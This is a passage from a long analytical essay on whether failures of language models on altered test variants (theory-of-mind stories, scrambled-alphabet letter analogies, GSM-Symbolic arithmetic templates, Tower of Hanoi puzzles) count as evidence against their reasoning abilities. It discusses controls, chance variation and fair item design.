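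Nobody seems to have run this test on these stories, but the second outcome looks more likely. GPT-4 could presumably have described what ice cream and jam look like if asked. The failures are therefore reasonable evidence that it didn't reliably work out what people know from what they can see, but weak evidence that it lacked the rest of theory of mind, which is consistent with its ability being real but narrow.

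Pi and colleagues similarly conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than human theory of mind. They point out that the versions the models passed look no more like Kosinski's stories than the ones the models failed, so resemblance to familiar stories can't explain the improvement. Their study doesn't fully explain Ullman's result, though, because they asked what Anna loves eating but never what she believes. In Ullman's transparent-bag test, the only question GPT-3.5 got right was the one about what Sam loves eating.

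### Wording that points to an answer

Hu and colleagues also accept that failing the transparent-bag task may not reflect a lack of theory of mind. Ullman is one of the three authors, so he is qualifying his own method.

Hu and colleagues still favour altered tasks in principle, but they expect the problem to get worse. As models improve, critics will need harder items to make them fail, and harder items tend to have longer stories, more characters, rarer words or more physics. Eventually the items may mostly test how well models handle those features. Hu and colleagues make an exception for models that developers plan to use where mistakes could cause emotional or physical harm. For those models, it may be enough to know that they fail, whatever the reason.

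Hu and colleagues also warn that turning a task for children into a written story changes it. A child watching puppets can choose what to pay attention to, whereas a reader generally assumes that the writer mentioned each detail for a reason. They illustrate this by adding to the transparent-bag story that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. Readers would already expect this of a plastic bag, so they may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

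A word or two can have the same effect. In one story by Shapira and colleagues, a computer engineer finds a hard drive that contains audio files but is labeled "video files". The story introduces the label with the words "yet, confusingly". Her boss tells her to ignore the label, so the expected answer is that she believes the drive contains audio. But the introductory words already suggest that someone will be confused.

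Kosinski's original popcorn story also introduces the label with "Yet". There the word hints at the right answer, because Sam really is mistaken. It could therefore have raised the models' scores on the originals and lowered them on the variants. Defenders who discount the failures because of this word should also discount some of the successes.

Ullman's cat stories contain a more serious example. The original ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, and Ullman kept this sentence in his variants. It conflicts with the rest of the story in the version where Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. In the variant that asks about Mark, which has the shortest list of demands, Ullman changed the sentence to say that neither man knows what happened while they were away. This is true in a sense, since nothing happens after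 Mark leaves, but a reader could take it to mean that Mark doesn't know where the cat is.

The order of the sentences may also matter. Ullman noticed that the label strongly affected GPT-3.5 when the character read it at the end of the story. In the study by Pi and colleagues, order made only a small difference. GPT-4 scored 40.36% when Anna looked at the container after reading the label and 36.07% when she looked first.

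Hu and colleagues didn't test how much these words affect models. Researchers could easily find out by deleting "yet" or the sentence about what John doesn't know and running the stories again.

### Checking that the model understood the change

When an altered task changes a background rule, the model may fail because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues tried to detect this with a "counterfactual comprehension check." For each altered task, they wrote a much simpler question whose answer differs between the usual rule and the new one.

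One altered task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is 10. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. To check that a model understood base 9, the researchers asked it for the number that comes after a given one. After 18 comes 20 in base 9, but 19 in base 10. A model that answers 20 has apparently understood the rule, so if it then gets the sum wrong, the reason must be something other than misunderstanding the rule.

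Wu and colleagues tested four models from 2023 on 11 tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all four models. The table shows four of GPT-4's results from prompts that asked it to think step by step.

| Task | New rule | Comprehension check | Score under the usual rule | Score under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 90% | 98.2% | 38.6% |
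| Saying what a program prints | Positions in a list count from 1 instead of 0 | 90.9% | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 100% | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Giving the positions of three objects in a room | The compass directions turn by 180 degrees | 100% | 98% | 9% |

A model can evidently state a rule correctly and still not use it. When GPT-4 was asked to place objects in a room, it had to give the new compass directions as part of its answer, and it did so correctly every time. But it placed all three objects correctly in only 9 rooms out of 100, when guessing would have given about 17.

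The chess errors look different. Wu and colleagues describe half of the openings as legal only under the usual arrangement and the other half as legal only under the new one, so a model that ignored the swap would get nearly all of them wrong. GPT-4 got about half right, so it was neither simply applying the old rules nor reliably applying the new ones.

The check also shows when a failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. On the programming task, GPT-3.5 scored 10.6% under the new rule but passed only 25.9% of the checks, so its low score may have more to do with misunderstanding the rule than with programming ability.

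Passing the check doesn't make the two versions equally difficult. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may be slightly harder because its sums have more digits on average. But the same is true of base 8, where GPT-4 scored 82.3% without step-by-step reasoning, compared with 23.4% in base 9. They think GPT-4 probably did better in base 8 because it is more common in the text that models learn from. With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, so its earlier failures don't show that it couldn't add in base 9.

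Some checks require part of the ability under test. To test whether a model understood the new rule for counting positions in a list, the researchers asked it what very short programs would print. A model that is bad at reading programs could fail this check even if it understood the rule.

The opposite problem is that a model may be able to undo the change. Suppose it has memorised a logic puzzle about dogs, and a researcher replaces "dogs" with "headphones" so that the statements are no longer true. The model could change the word back and repeat the answer it remembers. Its success on the altered puzzle would then be weak evidence that it can reason.

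Wu and colleagues conclude that good scores on familiar versions of a task aren't enough to show a general ability, and that models seem to combine some reasoning that carries over to new rules with habits that don't. In Pollock's terms, the failures undercut the argument from the original scores for a general ability, but don't show that the ability is absent.

Asking a model separately whether Sam can see into the transparent bag would also check comprehension. The question doesn't change the story, so it can't give away the answer as an added sentence might. But a correct answer wouldn't show that the model had used that inference when processing the story. Stating the inference in the story, as Pi and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the model failed because it hadn't made the inference.

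### A checklist for a fair variant

Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers describe a test's auxiliary demands, add control conditions for them and measure how people do. Together with the problems above, this suggests the following checks for anyone who wants to use a variant as evidence against an ability:

1. List what the original and the variant require, including how much memory and how many steps, and mark everything that appears only in the variant's list.
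2. Decide before running the test which of the new items belong to the target ability. It is too easy to decide this afterwards, once the model has failed.
3. For every other new item, either ask the model about it separately or supply it in the story. If a sentence is added, try another of similar length that doesn't supply the missing inference.
4. Remove words that hint at an answer, and sentences from the original that are no longer true or have become misleading.
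5. Score the variant together with the original, so that no single habit, such as always following the label, can pass both.
6. Report the score for each story and the score that guessing would give, as well as the average.
7. Give the same items to people.

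## Letter-string analogies with a scrambled alphabet

The hardest part of that checklist is deciding whether a variant requires anything new. Researchers have debated this in detail for letter-string analogies. Critics scrambled the alphabet so that a model couldn't rely on sequences it had seen in training. The researchers who made the original claim replied that the scrambled alphabet also required counting, which language models do badly.

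### One puzzle in two alphabets

Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies in 1985 as a simple setting for studying how people make analogies. Each puzzle shows how one string of letters changes, and the solver must change another string in the same way. For example, if f g h i changes to f g h j, what does u v w x change to?

The usual answer is u v w y, because the last letter moved forward by one. The puzzle also allows u v w j, on the rule that the last letter becomes j, but both sides in this dispute count only the more abstract answer, u v w y, as correct.

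Now suppose the alphabet has this order:

| Positions | Letters |
|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | x y l k w b f z t n j r q |
| 14 to 26 | a h v g m u o p d i c s e |

The matching puzzle is: if b f z t changes to b f z n, what does p d i c change to? The positions are the same as before, since b is the sixth letter of this alphabet just as f is the sixth letter of the ordinary one. One way to solve it uses only neighbouring letters:

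1. Find t in the list. The next letter is n, so the last letter of the string moved on by one.
2. Find c in the list. The next letter is s.
3. The answer is p d i s.

Another way uses positions:

1. Number the letters. The string b f z t is 6, 7, 8, 9, and b f z n is 6, 7, 8, 10.
2. The last number went up by one.
3. The string p d i c is 21, 22, 23, 24, so the answer is 21, 22, 23, 25.
4. Letter 25 is s, so the answer is p d i s.

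The position method requires accurate counting up to 25, while the neighbour method requires none. If the last letter moves two places, as when q a h v changes to q a h m, the neighbour method also requires a little counting. In the ordinary alphabet, a model probably needs neither method, because it has seen the letters in order so often that it can continue the sequence from memory.

### The claim about GPT-3

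Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles in the ordinary alphabet to GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles involved six kinds of change to the letter strings.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Move the last letter forward | a b c d → a b c e |
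| Move the first letter back | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d |
| Fix a wrong letter | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort the letters | a d c b e → a b c d e |

In harder puzzles, the new string also looked different from the first. For example, it might run backwards or have every letter doubled. Webb and colleagues call each such difference a generalization.

GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students' odds, mainly because it did better on puzzles with no generalizations. GPT-3 and the students did worse as the number of generalizations rose, and the same kinds of puzzle tended to be hard for both. Guessing can't explain these scores, because solvers have to write the answer and the number of possible strings is huge.

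Webb and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on verbal analogies, analogies between stories, and "digit matrices" (three-by-three grids of digits with a missing entry). They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an emergent ability to solve many kinds of analogy "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task.

De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated three of the experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose parameters are public. They confirmed the direction and statistical significance of the original effects for digit matrices and stories, but Mixtral did not outscore people on the letter strings. This suggests that GPT-3's lead over people on these puzzles doesn't extend to every capable model, though it leaves open how well GPT-3 could reason by analogy.

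### Scrambling the alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in training, since several web pages discuss them. They tested GPT-3 on 50 puzzles of each kind in the scrambled alphabet shown above. They also increased the gap between letters from one place to two. For example, x y l k became x y l k b.

GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of puzzle. On the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, it did about as well as it had on the ordinary puzzles. In those two, the answer contains only letters already in the string. The 121 undergraduates who took the same test did about as well as they had on the ordinary puzzles.

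Because the main test changed both the order of the alphabet and the gap between letters, Hodel and West also ran a test that changed only the order, to check that GPT-3 could process a scrambled alphabet. They required at least 30% of its original accuracy, which GPT-3 reached on all but one kind of puzzle. That threshold is low. The check also consisted of analogies, so a failure could mean either that GPT-3 couldn't follow the new alphabet or that it couldn't reason by analogy.

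According to Hodel and West, Webb had expected people to find the altered puzzles much harder too. Hodel and West's students didn't, but when Webb and colleagues later tested 99 people on puzzles with a gap of one and 97 others on puzzles with a gap of two, the second group did significantly worse. The two studies' results may differ because Hodel and West's students saw an example in the scrambled alphabet and solved ordinary puzzles in the same session, while the people in the later study did neither.

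In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) kept the gap at one and varied only the alphabet. They scrambled it by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and wrote 420 puzzles for each amount, plus 420 in the ordinary alphabet. They also wrote 40 puzzles using two invented alphabets of ten symbols each. They call puzzles in altered alphabets "counterfactual tasks", a term from Wu and colleagues.

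In an online test, 136 people attempted 14 puzzles each. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, but the models did worse in scrambled alphabets and worse still with symbols. The online participants did better on the original puzzles than the Los Angeles students had, and generally better than the GPT models. So the claim that GPT-3 outperformed people depended partly on which people took the test.

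Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models understood the scrambled alphabet by asking for the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time, even when one of the letters involved had moved, so it was good at the step the neighbour method depends on. When only two letters had moved, GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly in 49% of the cases that involved one of them, so its failures on puzzles that go backwards are weaker evidence about its ability to make analogies.

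People and the models also made different kinds of errors. In a sample of wrong answers, 39% of people's errors followed a valid alternative rule, such as always changing the last letter to j, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which people hardly ever did. We would expect this error from a model relying on memorised sequences.

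### Variants without an unfamiliar order

In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell extended their tests to harder letter strings, digit matrices and stories. Scrambling made little difference to the hardest letter strings, but people got only 26% of these right and GPT-4 about 20%, so there was little success for the altered version to test.

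They changed the digit matrices in two ways. In the original puzzles, the missing entry was always at the bottom right. They moved it to a random position in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in the other. They tested 301 people as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| | Original | Missing entry moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
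| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The results with symbols favour the defenders. Both models found patterns among unfamiliar symbols almost as well as among digits. Lewis and Mitchell had left out puzzles in which the digits go up or down, since the symbols had no order. The models' trouble with scrambled alphabets may therefore come more from using an unfamiliar order than from finding abstract patterns.

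The results with the moved entry favour the critics, because that variant adds no counting and no unfamiliar order. GPT-4 could also interpret the format well enough to identify where the gap was in all nine tests. A defender could argue that a gap in the middle requires the model to use entries that come after it, whereas a gap at the end only requires it to continue the text, as it was trained to do. People don't seem to find a middle gap any harder, but a language model might. GPT-4 still got almost half of these puzzles right, far more than it would by guessing.

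In the story task, the solver chooses which of two stories is more like a third. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 each of 18 problems twice, swapping the order of the answers. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first, but only 13 when the correct story came second. People scored 78% in either order. When the researchers reworded the correct stories so that they no longer matched the third story sentence by sentence, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72% and people from 78% to 70%, so the matching sentence structure had apparently helped both.

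The published version of the paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), has a narrower title that matches the models tested.

### The reply about counting

Webb and colleagues answered the critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025). They argued that a solver has to convert the letters of a scrambled alphabet into positions, which requires precise counting. If they are right, the variant adds an auxiliary demand, and premise 2 of the critics' argument is false.

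A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 solved 21.7% of puzzles in Hodel and West's alphabet, with gaps of one and two. When it was allowed to write and run computer code, its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the people tested (p = 0.92).

The preprint posted by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) under the same title shows how this worked. In one puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f the same way. It wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions in the scrambled alphabet, counting from 0. The program gave 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. GPT-4 then stated in words that the last letter had moved two places. A second program moved f two places and gave the correct answer, k w b t. Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code or told it that positions mattered.

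Several controls support the counting explanation. When Webb and colleagues told the model not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement didn't come from some other feature of the code-running version. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing before answering helped somewhat, but it still did worse than people. When asked for the distance between two letters no more than two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time, below the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five possible distances.

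They also considered whether this version of GPT-4 had seen the puzzles in training, because its training data extended past the date when Hodel and West published them. With code, it did about as well on a newly scrambled alphabet as on the published one. An older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before that date, did about as badly without code as the newer version did. Leaked answers are therefore an unlikely explanation.

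### Where GPT-4 still went wrong

Webb and colleagues scored the answers that involved code by hand, so they used only 120 puzzles, ten of each kind for each gap. If GPT-4 declined to answer, they asked again until it answered. Their error counts imply the following numbers of correct answers out of ten.

| Kind of change | Gap of one | Gap of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
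| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix a wrong letter | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |

The total is 70 out of 120, or 58%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The test is large enough to show that GPT-4 improved greatly, but too small to show that it closely matched people.

Trouble with counting doesn't explain the low scores on fixing and sorting. Once x k l y w has become 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, the wrong order is easy to see. However, in 16 of the 20 errors on fixing and 6 of the 14 on sorting, GPT-4 had followed a valid alternative rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting.

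The nine errors on extending a sequence with a gap of two are more revealing. GPT-4 didn't use code to check the gap in the example, and treated it as one. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence that counting limits the model. But GPT-4 had a tool that could count for it, and it seems not to have identified the need to check. Continuing with the next letter would work on nearly every sequence in its training data, but reasoning by analogy includes working out how the example differs from the usual pattern.

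### Does code remove a demand or do the reasoning?

A solver has to find the letters in the alphabet, work out how the first string changed, decide what the same change would be in the new string, and carry it out. In the worked example, GPT-4 wrote code to find the letters and carry out the change. It worked out the rule itself, which is the part of the task that most resembles analogy.

But the code also made the analogies easier, because it converted the letters to ordinary numbers and so restored the familiar sequences that the scrambled alphabet was supposed to remove. GPT-4's training data probably included many problems like changing 12, 13, 14, 15 to 12, 13, 14, 17. A model that could solve analogies only in familiar sequences might therefore also pass, provided it could convert the letters.

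Webb and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 found the conversion by itself. This is a good answer to the charge that the model merely mimics its training data, because seeing that a strange puzzle has the same structure as a familiar one is a kind of analogy. But the variant tests whether GPT-4 can find the pattern while the sequence is still unfamiliar, and the reply is a weaker answer to someone who doubts that it can.

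The reply also doesn't restore the original evidence about GPT-3, because a different model solved the puzzles with code. It does give a reason to discount GPT-3's failures on the scrambled alphabet.

### The critics' answer

In their later paper, Lewis and Mitchell respond to the preprint using the puzzle about b f z t. They argue that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet. They add that relying on positions violates the spirit of letter-string puzzles, because Hofstadter and Mitchell designed them to involve no arithmetic.

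The designers' intentions don't determine what a model needs to solve the puzzles. The argument about neighbours is stronger, at least for puzzles with a gap of one. GPT-4 named the next letter almost perfectly in Lewis and Mitchell's check, so it had the information the neighbour method requires. Its score of 10.8% on distances doesn't contradict this, because the method doesn't require stating a distance. The two teams also tested different versions of GPT-4.

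The results on symbol alphabets are also evidence against the counting explanation. The models did worst on these alphabets, even though they had only ten symbols and so required less counting than a 26-letter alphabet. GPT-4 had answered every comprehension question about them correctly. The comparison is imperfect because there were only 40 symbol puzzles, covering two of the six kinds of change. Lewis and Mitchell also point out that Webb and colleagues didn't test symbols with code.

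Still, answering a question about one letter is easier than using the answer in the middle of a puzzle. When GPT-4 worked without code, Webb and colleagues told it to give only its answer, so it had to find the rule and apply it without writing anything down. People could take their time and look back at the alphabet as often as they liked. They didn't need code because they could already do what it did for GPT-4.

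People working without tools are therefore the right comparison for checking that the altered puzzles make sense and have answers that others can find, which is how Hodel and West say they used their students' results. They warn against concluding more, since adults would probably outperform children on these puzzles and nobody would infer from this that children can't reason by analogy. People's success also can't show whether a puzzle requires something that is easy for people and hard for a model. Of the conditions Webb and colleagues tried, written reasoning is probably closest to how people work, and GPT-4 still did worse than people in that condition.

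### Controls that could decide it

A better control would give the order of the alphabet without numbers. Researchers could add a statement for every pair of neighbours, such as "n comes right after t", and shuffle the statements so that their order didn't reveal the answer. GPT-4 would no longer have to count, but the letters would be as unfamiliar as before. If it did as well as people, Webb and colleagues would be right about the cause of the failures. If it did no better than before, counting would be a poor explanation. Neither side reports such a test.

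Both teams have released their data, so researchers could also check whether GPT-4 made more errors on letters further along the alphabet.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, came closer to a decisive control in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026) by testing the same models on both analogies and the order of the letters. They gave 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults five simple puzzles in each of three alphabets: Latin, Greek and a list of symbols. They also ran four models 55 times each on shifted versions of the same puzzles.

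| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children in the Latin alphabet and much worse with symbols. The conditions favored the models, which could refer back to their earlier answers and saw a worked example that the people didn't. In the Greek puzzles, the models were given the names of the letters ("alpha", "beta" and so on) because they could recite the alphabet in that form. All four still did worse than with Latin letters, even though they knew the order.

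Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models which letter came one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets, although its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o did well in Latin and Greek, but its analogy score fell by 22 percentage points from Latin to Greek. Trouble finding letters doesn't easily explain either drop. It could explain Llama's drop, because Llama did well on this test in Latin and Greek but badly with symbols, and its analogy scores also collapsed with symbols.

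The test had only five questions for each rule. All the models did worse on shifts of two places than on shifts of one, so even Claude may still have some difficulty with counting. But the results for Claude and Llama suggest that the same variant can leave the task's demands unchanged for one model and not for another.

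## Failures that come from chance, scoring or faulty items

Both sides in the letter-string dispute agree that GPT-4 got the scrambled puzzles wrong but disagree about why. In other disputes, it is unclear whether the model really failed. A score can fall because the model was lucky on the original task, because the scoring penalises something other than a lack of the target ability, or because some items have no right answer. Each possibility is a reason to doubt premise 3 of the critics' argument, that the system robustly fails the variant.

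### Arithmetic problems from templates

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems that researchers often use to test models. It is public, so models may have seen the problems in training. To get around this, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates.

One of the original problems describes 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. The solver has to work out how many balls there are (14). A template replaces the names and numbers with new ones, under conditions that keep the answer a whole number. The researchers, most of whom worked at Apple, generated 50 problems from each template, making 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, showing each one eight solved examples and asking it to reason step by step.

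GSM-Symbolic also includes harder sets, which add one or two clauses that change the calculation. For example, in a problem about the price of a phone call, the new clauses add a third rate and a discount. Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of its problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

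The table gives the percentage of problems that six of the models solved.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
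| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. People still commonly cite the paper, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong about whether models from 2026 still fail. But the third and fifth columns are very different kinds of evidence. New names and numbers lowered these models' scores by at most eight percentage points, and two models did slightly better. The irrelevant clause lowered every model's score by at least 18 points.

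### How much a score varies by luck

Suppose a model would solve 90% of all problems of a certain kind, and a researcher gives it 100 of them at random. It will solve 90 on average, but sometimes the researcher will happen to pick more of the problems it can't do. If there are N problems and the model's true accuracy is p, the standard deviation of its score, which measures how far scores typically fall from the average, is

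√(N × p × (1 − p)) = √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3.

If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem on a 100-problem test, independently of the others, it will score between 84 and 96 about 97% of the time. If it scores 93 on one test and 87 on another, it may be equally good at both. If a researcher gives it 50 different sets of 100 such problems, its best and worst scores will typically be about 13 points apart.

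Luck alone may explain some of the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues thought noteworthy in models' scores on problem sets that differed only in names and numbers. Google's Gemma2-9B, for example, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. It solved 79% of the problems overall, and at that accuracy luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 18 points.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, then checked whether chance could also explain the drops from the original problems. For each model, they tested whether the difference was statistically significant, meaning that a difference that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the model were equally good at both sets. The difference was not significant for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the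 new problems and one did significantly better. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant result in 25 such tests.

Two of those four results are doubtful for another reason. Gemma-7b appeared to fall from 50% to 25.6%, and Llama3-8b to rise from 61% to 74.6%. In the results table, each model has the same score and standard deviation on the new problems as the version of it trained to follow instructions. But the two versions of each model scored very differently on the original problems, so the matching figures look like a copying error. That leaves two clear drops, both in weak models. Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%, and an early version of Mistral 7B fell from 42% to 30.5%.

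A difference that isn't significant may still be real, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a drop of a few points. Ivanova and colleagues therefore also tested seven models together, one from each family so that the results would be roughly independent. A difference this consistent, in either direction, would arise by luck about 4.7% of the time with the largest model in each family and 7.8% with the smallest. They call this weak evidence that models do worse on the new problems.

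### What a small drop could mean

If the small drop is real, it may be because the models had seen the original problems in training, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest, or because the new problems have bigger numbers. In the template about toys, the total ranges from 100 to 500, which excludes the original total of 62. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made mistakes in addition and estimated how much the larger numbers would lower their accuracy on this problem. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the range included the original numbers. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9. For Llama 3 8B the difference was only 0.8 points, and both estimates come from a single template.

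Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that arithmetic was not the problem. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. If a problem takes four calculations, this difference would still account for about two points of the model's eight-point drop in score.

Arithmetic slips explain even less of the drop on problems with two extra clauses. On these, 97.1% of the model's equations were correct. If each problem took six calculations and the model made no other mistakes, it would get 84% of the problems right, but it got 41.8%. These problems also require more reasoning than the originals, so the low score is only weak evidence that the model solved the originals by a shortcut.

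In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem will solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so treating her answers as random draws is misleading. If she can solve 79 of the 100 problems, she should solve the same 79 in every set, and her score shouldn't vary.

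The figures give this reply some support. Gemma2-9b's standard deviation across the 50 sets was about 3. It would have been 0 if the model had solved the same problems every time, and about 4 if it had been equally likely to miss every problem. So the model must have solved some problems in one set and missed them in another. But the numbers in the problems also changed between sets, and arithmetic slips would have the same effect. When the researchers changed only the names, scores still varied, but less.

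The reply also depends on the strict version of premise 1, in which a system with an ability passes every time. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people occasionally slip but believe this is very rare on school arithmetic, though they didn't test any people.

### Is an irrelevant clause a fair trap?

Luck can't explain the drop in accuracy when irrelevant clauses were added. GPT-4o fell from 95% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini lost 67 percentage points. Ivanova and colleagues repeated their tests on these results and found a significant drop for all 25 models.

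The models did fail, but the clause might still make the problem unfair. School problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need, and Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves suggest that the problems the models were trained on contained only necessary information. A model that has learned this convention will try to use every fact. A child who has spent years on such problems might do the same, much as readers of the theory-of-mind stories may assume that the writer mentioned each detail for a reason.

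How reasonable this is depends on the item. In the problem about Oliver, "but" suggests that the small kiwis matter, though a small kiwi is still a kiwi, as anyone who pictures the situation can see. A problem about Liam's school supplies is also fairly clear. Solvers are given the prices, told that they were 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90. The right answer is $291.

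A third problem is much less fair. Someone buys ten loaves of sourdough at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60, because donating items doesn't change what they cost. Both of OpenAI's models left out the donated items and answered $39. But the "if" makes the donation sound like a condition on the question, and a careful reader could conclude that the writer wants the cost of the remaining items.

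If the convention were the whole explanation, examples that break it should help. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight solved examples with eight that contained irrelevant clauses and solutions that ignored them. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In another test, they showed the models eight solved versions of the test question without the irrelevant clause, so that a model could copy the method and change the numbers. Several models still didn't recover, although some weaker ones improved a lot.

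These results are evidence that small models, at least, have real difficulty picking out what matters. The researchers didn't try telling the models that some of the information might be irrelevant, which Ivanova and colleagues suggest as a follow-up. Whether this difficulty also separates models from people depends on how people do on the same items.

### Puzzles that get longer

Another team at Apple, which included several of the same researchers, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the models four kinds of puzzle and made each one steadily bigger:

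- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. She may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends on a line with one empty space.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too.
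- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving the top block of a stack.

The main comparison was between two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "thinking" switched on, and versions of the same models that answered without long working. Each model attempted each puzzle 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole solution fail.

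On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero, which the researchers called a collapse. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When they were given a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, they still failed at about the same sizes.

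Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning. Critics replied that some of the collapse in performance came from how the researchers set and scored the puzzles.

### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing. One of his objections is that the answers were too long for the models to write out.

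To move a stack of n disks, the solver moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move. The last column of the table, which is about a different explanation, shows how often a model would finish without a mistake if it got one move in 150 wrong.

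| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
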